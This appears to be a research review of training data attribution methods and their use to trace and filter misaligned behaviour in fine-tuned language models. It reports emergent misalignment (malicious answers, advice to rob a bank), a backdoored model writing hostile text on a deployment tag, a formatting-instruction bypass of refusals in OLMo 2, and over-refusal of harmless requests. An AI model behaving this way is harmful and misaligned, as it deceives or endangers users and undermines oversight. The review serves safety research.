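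Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose every run with a certain post gives a probability of 0.30, while half the runs without it give 0.05 and half give 0.55. The average is 0.30 either way, so the post has no influence on the average, but a developer who removes it could get either 0.05 or 0.55. In one small regression test, the example whose removal changed the distribution of predictions most was not the one that shifted the average most. Removing it shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

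Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give the influence formula a better justification. They prove that unrolling, which follows an example's effect through every training step, converges to the influence function if training settles into a local minimum, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The loss can have several minima. In a regression test, the predictions from unrolling and from the influence function had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The proof requires long training with a suitably shrinking learning rate, so it doesn't cover models whose training stopped early.

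### Examples that matter together

Many behaviours come from groups of examples, and the usual score for a group is the sum of its members' scores. That sum can fail even in linear regression, where influence functions are supposed to work best.

The leverage h of an example measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself, from 0 to 1. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out that removing one example has 1/(1 − h) times the effect that the formula predicts. In the mean of four numbers, every leverage was 1/4, so the ranking was still right. When leverages differ, the ranking can be wrong. An example with a predicted effect of 1 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of about 1.1, while one with a predicted effect of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.6 has a true effect of 2.

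Duplicates make the problem worse. If the data contain c copies of an example, then

effect of removing all c copies / effect of removing one copy = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

If three copies of an example have a leverage of 0.3 each, removing all three has 2.1/0.1 = 21 times the effect of removing one, whereas adding up the individual effects would give 3. Removing only one has less effect because the remaining copies help to hold the line in place. In other cases, removing two examples has less effect than removing only one of them.

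Hu and colleagues found that recalculating the scores after each removal helps. This still doesn't guarantee finding the most influential group. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example with five points, in which point A has the largest effect by itself, so a procedure that removes one point at a time starts with A. But the three points with the largest combined effect don't include A, and removing them makes the fitted line flat.

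Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples to the ordinary sum of individual scores, based on the curvature of the behaviour measure. Suppose a test loss is ½(θ − 1)², θ is currently 0, and adding either of two near-duplicates to the training data raises θ by 0.6. Adding one lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.08, and adding both lowers it to 0.02. The ordinary sum predicts a fall of 1.2, which is more than the whole loss. The extra term corrects this to 0.48, which is exact here. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected scores tracked the effects of retraining without groups of examples substantially better than the ordinary sum did.

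### Removing a grammatical pattern and retraining

Sindlinger and co-workers tested retrieval more directly in *Under the Influence*. They removed from the training data every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern, trained a second model on the rest, and checked whether it could still use the pattern. They then tested whether influence scores for the original model ranked the removed sentences highly.

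The models had the GPT-2 architecture. Those trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens had about 125 million parameters, and those trained on 5.6 billion tokens had 356 million. The researchers tested each model on pairs of sentences and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with the full data and then without the pattern.

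| Pattern | Grammatical and ungrammatical example | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 58 → 62 | 60 → 57 | 75 → 31 | 75 → 50 |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 34 → 18 | 41 → 26 | 73 → 46 | 86 → 54 |
| "There" with quantifiers | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 92 → 69 | 97 → 88 | 98 → 93 | 98 → 91 |
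| Wh-islands | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 22 → 13 | 22 → 20 | 39 → 28 | 59 → 45 |

The check worked well for reflexives and negative polarity items at the two larger sizes. The models barely learned the wh-island pattern, and they mostly kept the "there" pattern after filtering. One likely reason is that the filters missed some sentences. In hand-checked samples, they caught 78% of those with the "there" pattern and 62% of those with the wh-island pattern.

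The researchers kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They scored five million training sentences with three methods, all of which compare compressed gradients. GradSim uses no Hessian, TrackStar estimates one from products of the compressed gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. A training sentence's score was its influence on the grammatical sentence minus its influence on the ungrammatical one. The next table gives the average percentage of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the pattern, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

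| Pattern | Pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| "There" with quantifiers | 69 | 77 | 78 | 86 |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37 | 15 | 50 |

K-FAC was the best influence method on all four patterns. The paper calls GradSim consistently the weakest, but it beat TrackStar easily on wh-islands. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, about the same as K-FAC on wh-islands, and lower than K-FAC on the other two patterns. Its perfect score on reflexives is unsurprising because the researchers had also used word matching to decide which sentences contained one.

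Some figures depend on how the researchers decided whether a model had learned a pair. When they adjusted the probabilities for sentence length, K-FAC's result rose to 46% for reflexives and fell to 28% for negative polarity items, where only eight pairs remained.

Sentences without the pattern were not necessarily mistakes, because most contained related constructions, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In a separate 2026 study that the paper describes, Dai and co-workers removed influential sentences that their grammatical filters had not matched. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences, so at least some of this indirect evidence mattered.

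Precision differed only modestly with the size of the training set for three of the patterns, but for reflexives it was much higher with less data. The reflexive result is hard to interpret because the model showed no clear ability to trace at 68 million tokens, where removing the reflexives from training slightly improved accuracy. Of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved at that size, 99% contained the same reflexive as the test sentence. For reflexives and wh-islands, precision was also only a little higher on pairs that passed the retraining check than on pairs that the model had not learned. A sentence may therefore score highly because it shares a word or structure with the test sentence, whether or not it taught the model anything.

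An investigator usually has a bad answer but no matched good one. Ranking by influence on the grammatical sentence alone worked nearly as well as using a matched pair for the "there" and wh-island patterns, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. This favours comparing a harmful answer with a harmless one where possible, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did for latents.

### Facts are harder to trace

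The same study tested facts from BEAR, a set of 7,731 multiple-choice questions about relations such as a country and its capital. A model counted as having learned a fact only if it ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. The study considered facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, which gave 601 facts for the 5.6-billion-token corpus and 3,221 for a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens.

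For each learned fact, they removed every sentence that named both entities, and every sentence that named just one, unless that entity was too common. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on the first corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. Models still recalled more than half of the facts that the original models had recalled, despite the removal of the text thought to support them.

The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, but it also gained 158 that the original model had got wrong. *Under the Influence* suggests that filtering helped by removing wrong answers that competed with right ones, such as "Warsaw" with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the losses and gains could also be random, because each model was trained only once. A substantial share of the 261 lost facts may therefore not depend on the removed text.

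For the facts that passed the check, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences from the first corpus named both entities, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia did. This is far better than chance, since the filter removed only about 1% of sentences in either corpus. TrackStar did best. In K-FAC's top ten from Wikipedia, 66% of sentences named only one of the entities, and about 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think that scaling all gradients to the same length gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

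According to the same paper, earlier studies also had difficulty tracing facts to training text. In 2022, Akyürek and co-workers fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't know, and BM25 found the relevant training text better than TracIn did. In 2025, Chang and co-workers found that BM25 beat TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact. The same year, Ruis and co-workers used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

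BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts in the controlled study, but the scoring rule put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting its score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so any sentence about France ranks as highly as one that also names Paris. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by its score for the correct statement alone.

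BM25's success shows that word matching works well for finding text that states a fact. It doesn't show which text the model learned the fact from, because BM25 would return the same list for a model that had never seen the corpus. A model could learn that Paris is a likely answer to questions about France from thousands of sentences that each mention Paris or France but not both. In that case, an influence method that ranks those sentences highly could correctly identify the cause and still fail the retrieval test.

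### How far the methods agree

Agreement between methods would be some reassurance when retraining is impractical. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, a November 2026 paper by Schoenegger and Roth, compares 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

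Methods from the same family often represented documents in similar ways, but their rankings agreed only moderately. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. A further test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents a different method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings.

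Schoenegger and Roth found almost no average rank correlation between plain gradient similarity and a Hessian-based influence function, yet each method predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Their predictor had a single weight, fitted separately for each test example, so it could only copy or reverse one method's order to predict the other's choices. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about +0.5 or −0.5. The two methods most likely agreed on some test examples and gave nearly opposite rankings on others, which cancelled out in the average. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the paper suggests that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents. Someone who used one method as a substitute for the other could delete the examples that restrained a harmful behaviour.

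The disagreements also had recognisable causes. BM25 often matched documents that shared a prompt template. Gradients, internal states and embeddings often grouped safety refusals with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated. This grouping might help a developer find the source of unwanted refusals, but it would mislead someone looking for text about a particular danger. The study has no record of which documents mattered, so it can't show which family of methods was right.

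### Scores as a filter

Filtering requires less precision than explaining a single answer. If a developer deletes 2,000 examples and half of them were harmless, the next model may lose very little. Missing harmful examples is more serious, especially when any remaining copy can preserve the behaviour. The share of relevant text in the top ten doesn't show how many relevant examples rank lower.

Scores can also do worse than random selection when developers use them to choose which training data to add. Heo and colleagues found this with standard influence scores when they selected instruction-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so the selected set was probably redundant. The researchers' own method lowers the score of a candidate that resembles the examples already chosen. It consistently beat random selection and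 was the best method on five of seven tasks.

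## Tracing misaligned behaviour to training data

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for training-example scores because researchers can retrain on the small fine-tuning dataset many times. In the original experiment, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two much larger Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four.

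Training on bad advice has the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o listed robbing a bank first when suggesting ways to make money quickly. Training on the correct answers did not cause misalignment. The researchers also found a sparse autoencoder latent for a "toxic persona" that was more active in the misaligned models and that they could use to steer a model towards or away from misalignment. They suggest that the bad data strengthens a harmful character the model had already learned to represent. These experiments treat each bad dataset as a whole, so they don't show whether some examples contributed more to the misalignment than others.

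### Which bad advice matters most

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned each model on 5,900 of OpenAI's examples of bad advice in one field (careers, cars or education). Most of their experiments used OLMo 3 7B. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and another language model rated every answer for alignment from 0 to 9. They counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned.

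An influence function needs a behaviour measure with a gradient, and the share of answers rated below 3 has none. The researchers instead used the log-probabilities of the sampled answers, each weighted by how far its rating was from the average for that question. Suppose two answers to a question have ratings of 1 and 9, so the average is 5. If a higher φ means more misalignment, then

φ = 4 × log p(bad answer) − 4 × log p(good answer)

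A training example that raises both log-probabilities by 0.1 leaves φ unchanged, while one that raises only the first by 0.1 raises φ by 0.4. The weighting cancels out whatever the answers have in common, such as fluent English.

The researchers scored the examples with EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation that makes influence functions practical to compute, and with the cosine similarity of gradients, which takes less compute and worked almost as well. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each filter, using four random initialisations and three data orders. The table gives approximate results for career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses.

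| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The scores therefore contain information about the examples, but filtering by them is a weak repair, since removing the most influential fifth of the examples prevented only about a ninth of the misalignment.

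Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did. Choosing the 5% by score could raise the misalignment rate to 60% or lower it to 20%. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the top 1% reproduced most of the misalignment and the bottom 1% caused hardly any. They also split the data into ten groups by score and trained on each group separately. Misalignment mostly rose with the group's score, so the scores are informative for ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

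Paulo and colleagues could not find out what made a training example influential. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. An example's length and loss predicted very little about its influence. One of the most influential answers told a digital strategist to avoid all formal education and post on social media at random, while one of the least influential recommended a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

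Part of the answer may be that some examples are better at teaching bad advice in general. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad answers to career questions themselves, from about 95% to slightly under 80%. The link with clear wrongness is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results, where subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice. The grading may explain some of that difference, because Wang and colleagues counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers.

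A developer can compute the scores once on a small model and use them to clean the data for others, but this works less well than using each model's own scores. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models usually had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own, and filtering for Qwen and Llama also worked best with their own scores. Rankings from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75–0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3–0.6 on car advice, and some were negative on careers and education. They were not clearly higher within a model family than across families.

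### When a classifier is enough

The career advice test was hard for WildGuard because all the examples were bad and the classifier correctly labelled them all as harmful, so it could rank them only by small differences in its confidence. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top fifth.

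The amount of data removed helps to explain this. If half the data is bad, removing a fifth of the dataset can eliminate at most two fifths of the bad examples, so it matters which bad examples are removed. A filter that can remove all of them only has to separate bad examples from good ones.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, removed the 6,000 with the highest scores and retrained the model. Their scoring methods include a probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's activations, and an activation method, which compares how fine-tuning shifts the activations on a training document with how it shifts them on test questions.

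| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge, which simply read each document, did best. With 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is within sampling error. The activation method removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment more. This fits the finding that bad examples differ in importance, but variation between the two training runs could also explain it. EK-FAC may have done better in the EleutherAI study partly because that study's φ contrasted good answers with bad ones.

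### Scoring influence on a trait

A score based on the probability of one text can pick up its incidental content. *Concept Influence* gives the example of a violent answer about revenge that also mentions identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The proposed remedy is to measure influence on a trait, such as "evil", which the method represents as a direction v in the model's activations. If a(x) is the activation vector for a test text x at a chosen layer, the behaviour measure is

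φ = v · a(x)

The score of a training example z is then the usual influence function, −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z).

The new score still takes the test text as an input, but it no longer depends on the probability of the text's exact words. On the revenge example, it pointed to training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

This costs as much as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and co-workers, who developed the method, reach a much cheaper score in five steps:

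1. Treat the Hessian H as the identity matrix, which ignores differences in curvature. The score becomes −∇φ · ∇L(z).
2. Apply the chain rule. Let J_x and J_z hold the rates at which the activations for x and z change with each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The score is then −vᵀMg, where M = J_xJ_zᵀ.
3. Treat M as the identity matrix too, which leaves −v · g.
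4. Replace −g with a difference in activations. Training moves the activations against g, roughly from those for the model's own answer y′ towards those for the training answer y. For a training question q, this gives the projection difference, v · [a(q, y) − a(q, y′)].
5. Drop the model's own answer. This gives the vector filter, v · a(q, y), which is a single dot product.

The paper omits the minus signs, but its last two formulas are the same as these.

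The final step can change the ranking. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the first training answer has activations (3, 1) and the model's own answer to the same prompt has (2.5, 1). The second training answer has (1, 2), and the model's own has (0, 0.5). The vector filter ranks the first answer higher, at 2.6 against 2.2, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, at 1.8 against 0.3. The first answer is strongly "evil", but the model would have written something similar anyway, so it has little to learn from it.

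Step 3 makes the strongest assumption, that a shift in the activations for the training text carries over unchanged to the test text. This is more plausible when the two texts are similar. The derivation is therefore better as a motivation for the low-compute scores than as evidence that they are accurate.

Kowal and co-workers tested the scores on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned: political opinions, medical advice, code, and solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on each mixture, removed examples by score, retrained, and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data best on all four. When the trait was sycophancy, the projection difference did better than Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice.

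Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could give a model a higher evil rating than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10. But half of the full mixture was benign, so selecting bad examples by any method would account for some of the increase. The comparison also didn't include a harmfulness classifier, which the EleutherAI and risky-finance results suggest would do well on mixtures like these.

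For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 and an ordinary influence function 1,161, or 20 times as long as the vector filter, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. The faster scores became unreliable when the training data was unlike the test questions. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, as we might expect if step 3 is at fault. In its summary of *Concept Influence*, FAR.AI recommends gradient-based scores in such cases and the faster scores when the training data resembles the test questions.

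The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by people. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also raised the score to 67, but raised the evil rating only to 0.8.

These tests all start from a trait the investigator already suspects, but a small experiment in the same paper did not. The researchers trained a 33-million-parameter model to write hostile text whenever a deployment tag appeared, then used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find directions that were new after that training. Scoring examples by their influence on the new directions identified the ones that had taught the model the trigger, with an average precision of about 0.95 out of 1. The model was tiny and its hostile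 output was crude, so subtler triggers may be harder to find.

### A harmful habit nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a fault that arose by accident in a public model, OLMo 2 7B, during preference training. This stage adjusts the model to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one in pairs of answers to the same prompt. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the prompt added "(no more than 50 words)". Adding formatting instructions to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

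Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built a probe from 150 such prompts. For each prompt, they took the average activations for the new, compliant answer and subtracted those for the old refusal, then averaged these differences to get the probe. They computed a matching difference for each training pair, accepted answer minus rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe. The top-ranked pairs had prompts for crude or sexual content, with an accepted answer that complied and a rejected one that refused.

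Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and dropping all pairs that involved the four ranked worst cut harmful answers by 84%. Each ranking method produced a different four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe. Both filtering and swapping made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

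The probe beat a gradient-based method and a language-model judge when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but did worse than both with the smallest filter. An investigator who wants to delete very little, or to read the top few hundred examples, might therefore prefer one of these slower methods.

### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

Filtering worked in these studies when a recognisable part of the data taught the behaviour. Rosser and Lee found that this is often not the case in general instruction tuning. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 varied examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold type, giving liberal political answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. For every behaviour except refusal, removing the highest-scoring 10% of examples worked no better than removing a random 10%, whether the scores came from judges, probes, activation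 methods or EK-FAC. The only other exception was a run in which the model had learned little of anything.

The failure with feelings is surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had learned an assistant character in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style data brings out the whole character. If so, the examples that taught the behaviour are in an earlier dataset, and searching the fine-tuning data won't find them. Rosser and Lee used a shortened training run, so the result may not fully apply to the complete one.

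### Rewriting the influential examples

If deleting the examples that influence functions select has little effect, the functions may have chosen the wrong examples, or deletion may be a poor way to use the right ones. Luo and co-workers separate these explanations in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They measured behaviour by the log-probability of declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted.

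They then kept the questions and replaced the answers with statements that no reliable answer was possible. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after training.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
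| Gemma 3 4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every model. In a comparison on the smallest model, it also worked better than rewriting examples chosen by TRAK, gradient similarity or a probe. Many of the lowest-scoring examples were confident answers to doubtful questions, so a new answer could reverse their effect on the model. In the examples the probe ranked highest, the response often already declined to answer, so there was less to change.

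The same contrast appeared for refusing harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The original model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. Deleting examples from either end of the ranking left the score at about 0.83. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples so that they complied reduced it to 0.42, while rewriting random examples reduced it to 0.63. Rewriting in the safe direction gave smaller gains and lowered the score on XSTest, which checks that a model doesn't refuse harmless requests, from 0.52 to 0.25.

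This does not contradict the EleutherAI result. That study removed a fifth of a narrow dataset and averaged over 12 runs, while Luo and co-workers removed 2.5% of a broad one, so they could much more easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

### Are gradients worth the cost?

Goodfire estimated that ranking all 378,000 preference pairs would cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with a language-model judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find 150 suitable prompts, the researchers started with 8,000 and generated 100 answers to each from two versions of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million answers. The gradient-based method used the same 150 prompts, so the probe is still cheaper than that method, but the judge did not require them.

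These differences matter less once retraining is included. Rosser and Lee found that retraining took most of their time and money, even though EK-FAC needed about two hours on eight high-end processors. A developer who plans to retrain several times can afford the method that gives the better ranking, if one does.

When the data mixes acceptable and visibly harmful examples, the evidence favours a judge or classifier, or, for a large dataset, a probe, which takes less compute. Gradient-based scores make more sense when every example looks equally bad, or when the training text is so unlike the behaviour that a reader would not connect the two. Even then, plain gradient similarity is worth trying before EK-FAC, since Paulo and colleagues found little difference between them.

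### What filtering and retraining establishes about cause

Removing examples and retraining is an experiment, so it can support a causal claim that a ranking alone cannot. The claim is that, with this model and training procedure, including a particular group of examples produces more of the behaviour than including a random group of the same size. The random comparison is essential because without it EK-FAC would have looked successful in the risky-finance test.

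Examples can teach a behaviour even if removing them changes little, as with the ten copies of a forum post. The career advice data is close to this case, since the model stayed badly misaligned when the most influential fifth of the examples was removed, and training on a random 5% was enough to misalign it. No small set of examples was necessary, so it would be wrong to call the top-ranked ones "the cause", even though they contribute more than their share.

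Swapping labels and rewriting answers repair a model's behaviour better than deleting examples does, but they provide weaker evidence of where the behaviour came from because they also teach the model something new. Goodfire's 30,000 swapped pairs include many new examples in which a refusal is preferred, and these could reduce harmful answers whatever had caused them. The 63% reduction from deletion is clearer evidence that the original pairs contributed. Similarly, the rewriting results show that changing influential examples is an effective way to teach a model new behaviour, but not necessarily that those examples taught it the old behaviour.

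Misalignment can arise without a dataset of bad examples that could be deleted. Wang and colleagues produced it through reinforcement learning, in which a model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded the incorrect ones. The grader is a more obvious cause of that misalignment than the answers are.

An investigator can strengthen the case by adding examples as well as removing them. Rosser and Lee did this for refusal. Training on coding problems alone had not increased refusals, but adding the quarter of the full dataset that a judge or probe had ranked highest brought them back, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top tenth.
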